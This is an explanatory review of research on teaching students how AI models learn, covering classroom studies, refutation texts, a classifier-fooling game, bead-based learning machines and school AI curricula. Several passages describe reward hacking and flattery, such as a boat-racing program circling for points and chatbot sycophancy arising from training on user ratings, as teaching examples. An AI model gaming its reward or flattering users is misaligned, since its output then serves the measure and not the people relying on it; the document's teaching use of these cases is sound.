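|---|---|---|
| Developers select the data | No significant change | 0.52 |
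| Developers evaluate a model by measuring its results | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Training is separate from use | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| The other four concepts | No significant change | No significant change |

The students improved on the concepts closest to what they had done. They had chosen data, measured results and finished training before putting the model into the app. The belief in continuous learning weakened most clearly, with significant improvement on six statements. Marx and colleagues point out that students worked on these concepts interactively, which fits Hake's results in physics. But interactive work can't be the whole explanation, because the students also worked interactively on data quality and their scores on it didn't change significantly.

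The storage belief didn't change significantly either. Marx and colleagues had expected it to persist or even grow stronger, because the workshop mostly hid the model's inner workings. They found no sign that it grew stronger.

The belief that the model saves a student's pictures and compares new ones with them probably persisted because it explains everything that happened in the workshop. More pictures help because there is more to compare with, and a figurine on a strange background causes trouble because no saved picture looks like it. In Teachable Machine, the student's pictures also stay on the screen next to the trained model. A teacher could provide evidence against this belief by exporting the model to a computer that doesn't have the pictures and showing that it still works.

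The belief may have weakened by too little for the researchers to detect. They tested changes on 51 statements and corrected for the number of tests, so only large changes counted as significant. For example, if 20 students changed their answer to a statement, about 18 of them had to change it in the same direction for the change to count.

### Why fewer students recognized the correct statement

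After the workshop, fewer students accepted that ChatGPT generates text "using rules it has learned itself." Marx and colleagues suspect this is because the workshop emphasized the role of developers. They cite two earlier studies in which students also saw AI as less autonomous after a lesson, and they advise teachers to explain what the model learns as clearly as they explain what developers do.

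The wording of the statement may also explain the drop. The workshop taught that a model doesn't keep learning by itself while people use it. A student who applied this too broadly might reject any statement that a model has "learned itself." Researchers could test this by giving half of a class a version that says "using rules that came out of its training." If the drop appeared only with the original wording, the students would have misread the statement rather than lost their understanding of the idea.

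The drop may have occurred partly because the only kind of model students saw from the inside was a decision tree, which looks just like a set of rules that a person wrote. But none of these explanations accounts for why the drop occurred for ChatGPT and not for face recognition.

### Weak transfer and the effect of earlier beliefs

Most of the significant changes were on questions about ChatGPT rather than face recognition, even though the students had trained a model to recognize images. Marx and colleagues conclude that students have trouble applying what they learn from Teachable Machine to the products they use, as an earlier study of Finnish sixth-graders also found.

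Weak transfer could explain why the students improved so little on face recognition, but not why they improved more on ChatGPT, which is even less like Teachable Machine. I suspect the phone is just a confusing example.

A phone's owner records her own face, much as the students recorded figurines, so she could reasonably think that users supply the data. Some phones also update their record of a face as it changes, so it is partly true that they learn continuously. A student could have understood the workshop well and still marked some of these statements "wrong."

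Marx and colleagues also checked whether students' earlier beliefs affected how much they learned. They separately counted two kinds of false statements each student had accepted before the workshop, those that treat a model like an ordinary program and those based on general beliefs about AI, such as that it is autonomous. Together, the two counts explained about 3% of the variation in how many more correct statements students recognized afterwards, a relationship that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that teachers may not need to adapt data-driven lessons to students' beliefs when the aim is to teach the core concepts, but still recommend addressing misconceptions directly.

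This is weak evidence that earlier beliefs don't matter. Each count combines several beliefs, so if the storage belief blocked learning only about storage, the effect would hardly show. The researchers also measured learning only by the correct statements students recognized, so a student who gave up three misconceptions without recognizing any new correct statement would count as having learned nothing. The average score before the workshop was close to what guessing would produce, so the counts may partly reflect luck.

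Overall, the results better fit the view that students assemble explanations from pieces than the view that they hold something like a theory. A student with a theory of how AI works should change her mind about the phone and ChatGPT together, and a firmly held theory should get in the way of learning. But the results are for the whole group, so they can't show whether individual students were consistent. All three accounts also hold that old ideas constrain new learning, so if earlier beliefs had no influence, that would count against all three.

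Chi's account offers a good explanation of why fewer students accepted the correct statement about ChatGPT. If students assume that someone must direct the system's behavior, a lesson that attributes less control to the machine would lead them to attribute more to the developers. In that case, the students who stopped accepting the correct statement should have started to accept that developers wrote the rules. Anyone could check this in the answers that Marx and colleagues published.

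### Training a small language model

Students who train an image classifier have to work out for themselves how what they learn applies to a chatbot. Pope and Tedre developed the Little Language Machine, a website where students train a tiny language model on their own laptops. Students choose a text, such as Shakespeare's works or a collection of children's stories, or supply their own. An indicator shows whether the text is long enough for the model they picked. One model has 4 million parameters and can take in 128 tokens at a time.

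Before training, the model produces random characters. The student can generate text from it at any point during training and see words and then more coherent passages appear within minutes. This is better evidence than a classifier provides against the belief that a model looks up its answers. The model runs entirely on her laptop, so it can't be searching the web, and a system that looked up its answers wouldn't be expected to start with gibberish and gradually improve. The belief that a model stores its training text is harder to rule out this way, because a small model trained for long enough on a short text will begin to repeat it word for word.

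Pope and Tedre tried the tool with 162 first-year students in an introductory computing course at a Finnish university, before the course had covered machine learning. The students explained in writing why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. They then trained models as homework, described what they saw and answered the same questions again. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of a failed web search or a bad translation into Finnish as the cause fell from 37 to 10.

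The fall in those explanations is encouraging, though a failed search is a good explanation when a chatbot does search. The rise in explanations that cite training data is harder to judge. Many students wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short. That was probably true of the models they had just trained, but it doesn't explain most errors of a model pretrained on trillions of tokens well. The students may have learned why small models fail and assumed that large ones fail for the same reason.

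Training data explains only some of a model's errors. The students trained their models only to predict text, without human ratings or a grader, so the exercise couldn't show them where flattery or reward hacking comes from. But the 38% figure leaves out students who gave another reasonable explanation, that the model works by probability.

### Biased pictures in Finnish classrooms

*Enhancing children’s understanding of algorithmic biases in and with text-to-image generative AI* (Vartiainen, Kahila and colleagues, 2024) reports on a spring 2023 study of 209 fourth- and seventh-graders from 12 Finnish classes. The children attended three workshops of one and a half to two hours, about a week apart. They trained classifiers with a tool much like Teachable Machine, then used it to make 71 apps, for example to recognize dance poses or dog breeds. *Pedagogical Framework for Cultivating Children’s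 Data Agency and Creative Abilities* (Kahila, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the researchers wanted children to work on open-ended, real-life problems instead of following step-by-step instructions.

In the third workshop, the researchers showed that the image generator Midjourney drew government leaders only as elderly white men. They explained that such systems train on pictures and captions from the web and pick up their biases. The children then looked for biases themselves. One group asked for a scientist and got "sullen old men with tornado hair and glasses." On 41 of the 53 completed worksheets, groups suggested a remedy that involved the data, such as putting more pictures of women scientists on the web.

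Before the first workshop, the children explained why an AI system might draw only boys for a soccer poster. About a week after the last workshop, they answered a similar question about pictures of gamers.

| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | 7% | 44% |
| People's attitudes, such as thinking that soccer is for boys | 36% | 23% |
| What the AI itself thinks or likes | 13% | 8% |
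| The choices of the system's makers or users | 5% | 2% |
| No real explanation | 39% | 24% |

Both grades improved by about the same amount, although hardly any fourth-graders had mentioned training data beforehand. It is impressive that so many children could still give this explanation after a week. But the third workshop had taught them this exact explanation, partly with examples about gender, so the test mainly measured whether they could remember it and apply it to a similar case. The University of Eastern Finland announced that children's understanding of AI had improved, which is a much broader claim than a question about one kind of error can support.

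Vartiainen and colleagues also classed explanations that cited people's attitudes as misconceptions. This was strict, because such attitudes are part of the reason the web has more pictures of boys playing soccer. They were generous to a fourth-grader who wrote that "the web has more pictures and content where boys play." They gave this answer full credit, although a child who thinks the AI searches the web for every picture could write the same thing.

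### How much of the process students need to see

*Can Children Understand Machine Learning Concepts?* (Hitron, Orlev and colleagues, 2019) tested which parts of the process matter. Thirty children aged 10 to 13 worked with a stick-shaped device that recognizes gestures, such as drawing a circle in the air. One group recorded and labeled gestures, tested the device and could go back to record more. Another recorded and labeled gestures but never saw how well the device recognized them. A third only tested a device that the researchers had trained.

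Before and after the activity, the children explained how the device could recognize a tennis stroke and how an everyday system, such as a self-driving car that stops for a child, works. The researchers noted which children mentioned that the system needs many examples, varied examples, and negative examples (examples of what it should not recognize).

| What children mentioned | Recorded and tested (10 children), before | Recorded and tested, after | Other two groups (20 children), after |
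|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis: many examples | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Tennis: varied examples | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Tennis: negative examples | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Everyday system: many examples | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Everyday system: varied examples | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Everyday system: negative examples | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The children who recorded gestures without testing them are the most informative comparison. Because they never saw the device fail, they had no way to find out that the amount and variety of their data mattered. The children who only tested the device had little chance to do well, because the researchers scored only ideas about collecting data.

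All ten children who did both could explain the three ideas when describing the activity itself, so some of what they learned didn't carry over even to tennis. Scripted hints may also explain part of their advantage. If a child didn't understand the system's functions, the researcher could say, "The device knows only what you trained it to know." Children who tested their own training probably had more chances to hear this.

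This study doesn't show that hands-on training weakens the storage belief either. Hitron and colleagues counted it as accurate when a child said that a self-driving car compares what it sees with "huge databases of photos." That would fairly describe the study's own device, which recognizes a movement by comparing it with recorded ones. The children couldn't know this, because the researchers had hidden the method.

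*Teaching Machine Learning Fundamentals with LEGO Robotics* (Sydora, Er and Muehlebach, 2026) describes a two-day course that lets students aged 12 to 17 see how the method works. One robot tells apples from bananas by finding the most similar fruits among those that students have measured, so it has to keep the measurements. Another throws a ball at a target, using a straight line that students fit to their measurements of motor speed and distance. Once the line is fitted, this robot needs only its slope and intercept instead of the measurements.

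A teacher could use this pair to show when the storage belief is right and when it is wrong. It is unknown whether students would draw that conclusion, because the evaluation covered only 14 students, had no comparison group and relied on students rating their own understanding.

### How strong the evidence is

| Study | Students | Comparison group | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | 83 ninth-graders | None | Immediately after the workshop |
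| Pope and Tedre | 162 first-year university students | None | After the homework, in a one-week unit |
| Vartiainen and colleagues | 209 fourth- and seventh-graders | None | About a week after the last workshop |
| Hitron and colleagues | 30 children aged 10 to 13 | Two groups that did only part of the activity | Immediately after the activity |

Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of an improvement came from the lesson. This matters most for the Finnish school project, which ran for several weeks in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was constantly in the news. It matters less for the larger changes seen within a single afternoon, though students may still do better on a test because they have seen it before.

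Hitron and colleagues did have comparison groups, and their results are good evidence that children need to test the models they train. But they acknowledge that they didn't compare hands-on learning with other kinds. Neither did the other three studies, so we don't know whether training a model teaches students more than a clear explanation of the same facts, which would take much less time. A fair test would give one class the workshop and another a demonstration by the teacher, and test both classes immediately and some months later.

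The way researchers asked their questions probably explains some of the difference in results. The two Finnish studies found large increases in answers that mention data, but a student can mention data and still believe that the model stores it. Marx and colleagues had students judge separate statements about storage and found no significant change. This result is compatible with the Finnish findings, and it is more relevant to a teacher who wants to change students' beliefs about storage.

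The students' ages also limit the conclusions, because the only study of these that had students train a language model took place in a university computing course. School students may find the Little Language Machine just as useful, but they would probably need more guidance than a homework assignment provides.

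## Teaching by refuting beliefs, breaking systems and opening models

Training a classifier left most of the ninth-graders' beliefs about how a model works inside unchanged. Teachers can also refute a belief directly, have students make a system fail, or use a model simple enough to work by hand, but researchers have tested these approaches less. Kreinsen, Grospietsch and Schulz (2024) observe in *Towards conceptual change in computer science education* that most studies of students' ideas about computing have described the ideas without trying to change them.

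### Refuting a belief

A refutation text about the belief that programmers wrote a chatbot's answers might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | You ask a chatbot for a poem about your dog Biscuit and a broken umbrella. Where does the poem come from? |
| Belief | Many people think that programmers wrote the chatbot's answers in advance, or wrote the rules it uses to produce them. |
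| Refutation | This is not how it works. Nobody at the company has heard of Biscuit, and nobody there could write rules for everything people might ask. |
| What is true | People at the company did write computer code, choose the training material and decide what counts as a good answer. |
| Correct account | Their code runs a process called training. The chatbot's model contains billions of numbers. Training adjusts them again and again so that the model gets better, first at predicting text and then at giving good answers. The finished model uses these numbers to work out your poem piece by piece. |
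| Task | A chatbot says that Paris is in Italy. Could a programmer fix this by finding the line of code that says so? Explain. |

The fourth part matters because the belief is partly true. It comes before the correct account so that students finish by reading about training rather than about developers. The developers' role may have confused some students in Marx and colleagues' workshop.

Kreinsen, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Conceptual Change regarding Artificial Intelligence in Computer Science Education*, tested a text of this kind with 76 German students in grades 10 and 11, including a control group. Priebe (2025) interviewed Kreinsen about the study for *How Can School Teaching Effectively Provide Informatics Knowledge?* Many of the students had agreed beforehand that all of ChatGPT's answers were preprogrammed. The text started from that belief, kept what was useful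 in it and explained step by step how ChatGPT turns an input into an output. Students also did tasks that made them reflect on the text.

A week later, their understanding of how ChatGPT produces answers had improved significantly. Marx and colleagues point out that the study reported no effect sizes or learning gains, so we don't know by how much. If the researchers compared two groups of 38 directly, the measured difference would have had to be at least about 0.46 standard deviations to reach significance, which is a moderate effect. But if they compared each student's answers before and after, a smaller change could have been significant. Small studies that reach significance also tend to overestimate effects.

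The test also measured whether students agreed with the text's explanation, so they could do well by remembering it. Kreinsen told Priebe that researchers could next compare refutation texts with ordinary textbook passages. Until someone does, we can't rule out that the explanation alone produced the improvement, but the refutation probably helped, since refutation texts have had an advantage in other subjects.

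The belief in this study, that someone wrote every answer in advance, was also narrower than the belief that AI behavior is programmed. A student who gives up the narrower belief can still think that someone wrote the rules for producing answers, so the sample text mentions both the answers and the rules.

Teachers can also challenge beliefs in conversation. Marx and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Kim and colleagues in which targeted questions and prompts to reflect helped middle school students revise their ideas. Fourteen students attended a week-long summer camp in the United States. In one activity, they placed themselves on a scale from 0 ("not AI") to 100 ("AI") to rate objects such as toasters and washing machines, and teachers asked for their reasons. Some students began the week thinking AI was built to be smart and needed no training, but by the end students were saying it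 needed plenty of good data.

The camp had no comparison group, and the students were volunteers, most of them already interested in computing or science. They also trained models that week, including tic-tac-toe programs that played in a tournament, so their progress can't be attributed to the questions alone. The researchers also judged progress inconsistently. At the start of the camp, they treated the statement that AI can think by itself as naive, but they later treated a similar remark as a sign that a student could tell AI from ordinary automation.

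One advantage of questions over a text is that a teacher can adapt them to what a student says. For example, if a student stops saying that programmers wrote a chatbot's answers and starts saying that the chatbot stored them, the teacher can ask about the new belief next.

In his article, Bahr cites his own 2026 study, *Towards a Conceptual Change of 7th Grade Students regarding Artificial Intelligence*, as evidence that some beliefs about AI stay stable even after teaching. The article doesn't say which ones, so teachers can't use it to tell which beliefs need more than one lesson. He recommends drawing out students' beliefs first, for example with concept cartoons, in which characters offer competing explanations. Activities that conflict with those beliefs can then follow.

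The main weakness of refutation is that it corrects one belief at a time and depends on the writer being right. A text that answers "AI thinks like a person" with "chatbots only repeat their training data" would persuade readers to replace one misconception with another.

### Breaking a system

Hilke, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Breakable Machine*, describe a free classroom game for students aged 10 to 15, who try to fool an image classifier:

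1. The teacher chooses a label, such as "doctor" or "astronaut." Students join on their phones and point the cameras at themselves.
2. They try out clothes, props, lighting and backgrounds while the screen displays how confident the classifier is in the label.
3. A leaderboard at the front of the room displays the pictures with the highest confidence, so students can borrow each other's tricks.
4. The teacher can switch on a heat map of the parts of a picture that contributed most to the result, and can let students look through the training pictures.

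In one example, the classifier labels an empty drinking glass "astronaut" with high confidence, probably because every astronaut in the training pictures has a round glass visor. Students can produce this kind of shortcut learning themselves, and it is hard to reconcile with the belief that AI is exact. The example also shows that a confident answer can be wrong, which students easily miss when they see a high percentage.

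The heat map shows which parts of the picture most affected the classifier's answer, but not which features mattered. It divides the picture into a seven-by-seven grid, so a bright patch over the glass could come from the shape, the shine or the transparency. Students can test this by holding up a round plate and then a square glass. If the plate works and the square glass doesn't, the shape probably matters more. Without a step like this, a student can win by trying props at random or copying the leader, and learn little. If everyone wrote down a prediction before each attempt, the game would become a predict, observe and explain lesson.

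Hilke and colleagues left the evaluation for later work, so there are no results yet. The closest evidence is the wolf and husky experiment, in which most of the graduate students who trusted a bad classifier stopped trusting it once they saw which parts of each picture it used. Ten-year-olds may need more help. The game could also strengthen the storage belief, because a student who finds the visor in the training pictures may conclude that the classifier compared her glass with those pictures.

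Some teachers demonstrate a failure instead of having students cause one. The Associated Press story *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026) describes a training session for educators in Charleston, South Carolina, in the summer of 2026. Amanda Bickerstaff, the head of AI for Education, asked an AI tool to "create a map of the world." The map labeled Mali "Mail," Egypt "Sopth" and Libya "Africa," and misspelled the names of dozens of other countries. Bickerstaff recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants to keep children from trusting these tools too much.

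Students may well trust the tool less after seeing this map, but they may also draw wrong conclusions. One is that AI doesn't know geography, which a teacher can correct straight after the map by showing that a good chatbot can name all six of Libya's neighbors in words. A more damaging conclusion is that AI errors are easy to spot. An invented dissertation title is much harder to recognize as an error than "Sopth", so a student who expects errors to be funny may trust anything that looks polished. Charleston's own course for students has a better example, in which a chatbot helps with a research paper and confidently cites studies that don't exist.

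Students may also decide that AI is simply bad. Ray Knauer, a teacher who attended the Charleston training, told Gecker and Bynum that he didn't want to scare students away from AI or encourage them to run to it. His worry is reasonable, because a student who thinks AI is useless will judge its answers as poorly as one who thinks it is infallible. She will also be unable to explain a system that proves theorems. Kristina Yamada of Utah's board of education suggests telling younger children that a program or a robot can lie. That is easy to remember, but "lie" is a poor description of errors like the misspelled map, because lying requires knowing the truth and hiding it.

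The map demonstration will also stop working. Image generators have become much better at lettering, and a chatbot that can run programs can draw the map from a file of borders and names, with every country spelled correctly. A student who learned that AI can't make maps may then decide that the lesson was wrong, or that developers have eliminated AI errors.

A demonstration has lasting value only if it explains why the error happened and when to expect similar ones. One likely explanation for the errors in the map is that an image generator learns to make whole pictures that resemble its training pictures. In a picture of a million pixels, a letter measuring ten pixels by ten covers 0.01% of the area, so getting it wrong hardly affects how the picture scores. Students can test this explanation by asking for a poster with one large word, which should come out better than dozens of small labels.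 The explanation still holds when a later tool draws a perfect map, because developers can train a model specifically on lettering or give it another way to draw.

| Demonstration | Conclusion that won't last | Explanation that should last |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled map | AI can't make maps | Training improves what the measure rewards, and small letters count for little |
| Glass labeled "astronaut" | AI can't recognize astronauts | A model may rely on any feature that accompanied the label in its training pictures |
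| Invented study | AI can't give real sources | A title follows no pattern that a model could learn, so without a search it may produce one that only looks real |

A teacher can check what students learned by asking, "A new model draws the map perfectly. Does that make the studies it cites more likely to be real?" Students who understood the explanations will want to know whether the model can search, while those who learned only that AI is bad at some things will have no way to answer.

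### Opening a model

School students usually open a model by working with one so small that they can operate every part. The best-known example is made of matchboxes. According to Biolab's *Game playing and reinforcement learning*, the AI pioneer Donald Michie used 304 of them in 1961 to build a machine that learned noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Each box stood for a position in the game, and the colored beads inside stood for possible moves. Michie shook the box for the current position to select a bead, then played that move. He added beads after a win and removed them after a loss. Training took 220 games over two days.

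Hexapawn, which the writer Martin Gardner invented, is small enough for a classroom. Each player has three pawns on a three-by-three board. Pawns move one square forward and capture diagonally, as in chess. A player wins by getting a pawn to the other side or leaving the opponent unable to move. A machine that plays second, as black, needs at least 37 drawers, according to the University of Manchester's *Hexapawn*.

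Suppose the opponent always starts by moving the middle pawn forward. The machine can capture that pawn (represented by a red bead) or advance one of its own side pawns (a blue bead). Advancing is a blunder, because the opponent's middle pawn can then capture the other side pawn and reach the far row. Capturing wins if the machine plays well afterwards. The drawer starts with three beads of each color. After each game, students add a bead of the color drawn if the machine won, or remove the drawn bead if it lost.

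| Game | Bead drawn | Result | Red beads | Blue beads | Chance of the blunder next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 1 | Blue | Loss | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 2 | Red | Win | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | Red | Loss | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 4 | Blue | Loss | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | Red | Win | 4 | 1 | 20% |

In game 3, the machine made the right first move and still lost a red bead. Its mistake came on the next turn, when it captured again and left its last pawn blocked. Students take away the bead for that move too. As the later drawer loses its bad beads, capturing on the first move leads to more wins, and the red beads build up. The same difficulty can arise in reinforcement learning for a chatbot when a grader scores only the final result, because good steps may come before a bad ending.

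The drawers give students evidence against two beliefs. People wrote the rule for moving beads, but no rule against advancing. The drawer doesn't store the games either. Its four red beads and one blue could also have come from two losses with blue and one win with red, so nobody could tell from the beads whether the machine had played three games or five.

The machine can also illustrate a kind of reward hacking. It gains beads for winning, however good or bad its moves were, so if an opponent keeps missing winning moves, the machine's blunders will sometimes be rewarded. It then gets better at beating a careless classmate but worse at choosing good moves.

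But the machine also has a drawer for every position, so it works as a lookup table. A student with the lookup belief could take this as confirmation, even though a language model has no drawer for each text it might receive. People also have to work out the positions and legal moves in advance, which looks a lot like programming. And because the machine changes after every game with a user, it fits the belief in continuous learning. A teacher can address this last problem by announcing after 30 games that training is over and having the class play on without moving any beads. *Using Matchboxes to Teach the Basics of Machine Learning* (2022) discusses the misconceptions that such boxes might cause and whether there are better alternatives.

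The evidence is modest. Marx and colleagues report that Mühling and Große-Bölting (2023) studied secondary students who played with a learning machine based on Hexapawn. Some of the students' ideas about machine learning changed, but only moderately. The students were not asked to reflect on what they had seen, so a lesson that included reflection tasks might do better.

*Data cards* open a different kind of model, the decision tree. Fleischer, Podworny and Biehler published a version for middle schools in 2024. Suppose 12 cards describe snacks, and a dietitian recommends six of them. Students look for the question that best separates the two kinds:

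- "Does it have less than 10 grams of sugar?" puts seven snacks in one pile, six of them recommended, and five in the other, none of them recommended. If students label each pile by its majority, they make one mistake.
- "Does it have less than 10 grams of fat?" makes two piles of six, each with a majority of four to two, so they make four mistakes.

Students therefore put the sugar question at the top of the tree and look for a second question to correct the remaining mistake. They then test the tree on new cards.

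Because the students chose the questions, the tree may strengthen the belief that behavior is programmed. A teacher can reduce this problem by giving two groups the same procedure and different cards. If the trees differ, the difference must come from the data. A computer can also follow the procedure by trying every question and keeping the one with the fewest mistakes, so that no one chooses the rule.

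Marx and colleagues adapted these materials for the end of their workshop and conclude from its results that lessons have to go beyond black boxes. They may be right, but the failure of a lesson that mostly hid the model isn't evidence that opening one works. The main weakness of the approach is that a drawer of beads is very different from a chatbot. Students may find it even harder to apply what they learn from the beads to a chatbot than what they learn from Teachable Machine.

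### Which approach changes which belief

The table compares these approaches with model training. "Untested" means that none of the studies described so far measured the approach's effect on that belief.

| Misconception | Approach followed by a significant improvement | Tried without significant improvement | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed behavior | Refutation text | Training a classifier | Breaking, opening |
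| Storage | None | Training a classifier | Refuting, breaking, opening |
| Exactness | None | Training a classifier | Refuting, breaking, opening |
| Continuous learning | Training a classifier | None | Refuting, breaking, opening |
| Autonomous data acquisition | Training a classifier (one statement only) | None | Refuting, breaking, opening |
| Quality through quantity | None | Training a classifier | Refuting, breaking, opening |

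Almost every entry is based on a single study. The workshop behind the "training a classifier" entries included the short lesson on decision trees. Kim and colleagues' camp is missing because it combined several approaches, though its students came to talk more about data quality. The lookup belief is missing too, because Pope and Tedre designed their study to describe students' explanations, not to measure what each student had learned.

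The two methods have succeeded with different beliefs, so the table gives no general reason to prefer refutation to model training. A teacher could reasonably use a refutation text to address the belief that AI behavior is programmed, and have students train a model to show them that training is separate from use. Breaking a classifier seems to suit beliefs about exactness, and the bead machine beliefs about storage, but these two pairings are guesses.

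The storage belief is the best candidate for the next experiment, since training models didn't shift it and a text takes only a few minutes to read. Researchers could repeat the Teachable Machine workshop and give half the students a short refutation of the storage belief, while the other half read an ordinary passage with the same facts. They would need about 190 students, more than twice as many as Marx and colleagues tested, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.41.

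## What school curricula say about training and failure

A school's curriculum largely determines whether its students get any of these lessons. The best-known curricula all include learning from data in some form. They have much less on post-training, and the failures they cover are mostly bias and false information.

### Five curricula on four questions

An association of AI researchers and an association of computer science teachers started the American initiative *AI4K12* in 2018. It organizes AI around Five Big Ideas: perception, representation and reasoning, learning, natural interaction, and societal impact. For each idea, a chart sets out what students should know at different ages. The chart for learning is a working draft from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

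*UNESCO's AI competency framework for students* (2024) has 12 competencies, one at each of three levels in four strands: a human-centered mindset, ethics, techniques and applications, and system design.

The European Commission and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, released a draft of their joint *AILit framework* in May 2025 and the final version, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), on June 18, 2026. It has 19 competences in four domains: Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI. No school has to follow it, but ministries have a reason to because, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026), it contributes to PISA 2029, the first round of the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds to cover media and AI literacy. That part of the test mainly measures how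 well students navigate media that AI influences, so its scores may reveal little about where students think a model's behavior comes from.

*Day of AI* grew out of RAISE, an initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In August 2026 it launched a free American curriculum for preschool through grade 12. Day of AI says it has reached over five million students. The table covers the five lessons of its Australian program because researchers have evaluated them.

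The United Arab Emirates made AI a compulsory subject in state schools, from kindergarten to grade 12, in the 2025–26 school year. The subject's official outline covers seven areas, including data and algorithms, software use, and ethical awareness.

| Curriculum | Is behavior learned from data? | Post-training | Failures named | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4K12 | Yes: "Computers can learn from data" | Reinforcement learning, but not its role in chatbots | Mainly biased data | Partly, by contrasting how people and computers learn |
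| UNESCO | Yes, under "AI foundations" | Not one of the 12 competencies | Mainly bias and risks to privacy and safety | Not one of the 12 competencies |
| AILit | Yes: some systems "can learn patterns from data" | Reinforcement learning, in one background statement | Hallucinations, bias, misinformation, manipulation | Yes, in one of the 19 competences |
| Day of AI Australia | Yes: "how AI learns from data" | Not in the lesson outlines | Bias, misinformation, deepfakes | Not in the lesson outlines |
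| United Arab Emirates | "Data and algorithms" is one of the seven areas | Not one of the seven areas | Mainly bias | Partly, as younger pupils compare machines with people |

Teachers may cover things that an outline leaves out, so the entries for outlines are weaker evidence than they look. The AILit framework is much more detailed, so readers can check its wording against the misconceptions researchers have found.

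### Where the wording helps and where it misleads

The AILit framework's best answer to the belief that AI behavior is programmed is a trash-sorting activity. The class first considers why random outputs would sort trash badly. Students then direct a classmate, who plays a robot, to sort pictures by fixed criteria, and watch what happens when a new picture fits none of them. Finally, they explore how a system could use patterns in data instead. This order creates a simple form of cognitive conflict because students see written rules fail before they hear about the alternative. The last step is weaker because the framework suggests a class survey as the data, and students could easily turn the results into another written rule.

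Lessons that contrast written rules with data-driven systems are fairly rare. *Mapping data literacy trajectories in K-12 education* reviewed 84 studies and found only 22 in which students worked with both. Nine of these went directly from rules to a model whose workings students couldn't see, and just two put a step in between. In one of those two, students looked for features in pictures of leaves, built a decision tree by hand and then examined an app that identifies leaves.

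The trash-sorting activity weakens the belief that people program an AI's answers, but another AILit activity could strengthen it. This second activity, listed under the competence on misconceptions, asks students to explain how AI tools produce outputs by "focussing on programmed processes rather than human qualities." A student who follows this advice will say that someone programmed the chatbot's answers instead of saying that it understands her. Replacing "programmed" with "trained" would avoid the problem.

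The framework gives two examples of myths for students to correct, "AI understands like humans" and "AI is always correct." The examples don't include the storage belief, which is one of the hardest to shift, or the belief in continuous learning. One background statement might even encourage the latter. The statement is that AI systems can gather data while people use them, and that this data influences outputs "in real time." That is true of a recommendation feed and of a chatbot's notes about a user, but the statement omits that the model itself stays the same.

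Another background statement is hard to defend because it lists "originality" among the things that AI lacks and only simulates. That claim was already doubtful when PISA's governing board approved the framework in April 2026, because AI systems had been finding new mathematical constructions since at least 2023. Claude's counterexample in the invariant subspace problem has made it more doubtful. A teacher could drop that word and keep the rest of the statement, which is mostly about emotions and ethical reasoning.

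Post-training appears in one place. *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the German edition of the OECD and European Union's framework, explains that training can include reinforcement learning, in which systems improve by trial and error using feedback and rewards. Only one of the 19 competences refers to this statement. In its three classroom activities, students choose data for a recycling tool, group animals and survey their classmates, and none of these involves a reward. The competence is in the Shape AI domain, which is for students who have mastered the other three domains, so many students will probably never reach it.

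### Lessons on misaligned goals

By checking an output, students can spot most of the failures these curricula name. In one AILit activity, students compare a chatbot's restaurant recommendations with other sources. Reward hacking is harder to notice this way because the output may look successful. None of the 19 AILit competences mentions reward hacking or misaligned goals, and none of the lesson evaluations described so far covered either topic.

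The framework twice comes close to explaining how training can cause failures. It describes AI systems as producing outputs that are statistically likely to reach an objective or earn a reward, but it doesn't discuss what happens when the reward differs from the real purpose. It also has students look at screenshots of chatbots and discuss how "overly-agreeable responses might be engineered to increase engagement." This usefully raises the problem of flattery, but "engineered" suggests that someone intended it. Companies do design features such as streak counts to keep people coming back, but the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update was an unintended result of training on users' ratings. Students who have learned to look for someone who intended the behavior will misunderstand that case.

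A teacher could turn another AILit activity into a lesson on misaligned goals with little extra work. In small groups, students define what would make a music recommender successful. If a group chooses minutes of music played, the teacher can describe two systems. One suggests songs that a listener loves, and she plays them for 40 minutes. The other starts new songs automatically and keeps playing for 90 minutes after she has left the room. The second system scores higher on the group's measure. Students can try to fix the measure, then look for ways around one another's fixes.

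Teachers can also show real cases. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, rewarding it for points instead of for finishing the race. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It still scored about 20% higher than human players on average. Nobody wrote a rule telling it to do this, so the example also counts against the belief that AI behavior is programmed. Students should then apply the idea to a chatbot, or they may conclude that only game-playing programs go wrong in this way.

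### What the Day of AI Australia study measured

*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one-day workshops in three government high schools in New South Wales. The students were in Years 7 to 10 and mostly girls, because two of the schools were girls' schools. All students had a lesson on how AI works and one on ethics. Depending on their school's timetable, they then had either two lessons on safety and misinformation or one on careers. The researchers analyzed 205 surveys from before the workshops and 163 from after.

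Students rated their own understanding clearly higher after the workshop. A randomly chosen student from after the workshop would give a higher rating than one from before about 72% of the time for understanding how AI systems are trained, and about 75% of the time for general knowledge about AI, counting ties as half. Of the 133 students who wrote down what had been most useful, 85 mentioned how AI works or how people train it.

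The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match each student's answers from before and after the workshop. At one school, 35 students didn't hand in the second survey, and they may have been the least interested. Their absence probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If those 35 had rated their understanding of training as students did before the workshop, the 72% would fall only to about 68%.

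The larger problem is that these are self-ratings, which had almost no relationship with test scores in the studies of German speakers that Verí combined. The Australian study is good evidence that students felt they had learned something, but it can't show whether they had given up a misconception.

One part of the survey did have right and wrong answers. Students marked which of several products use AI.

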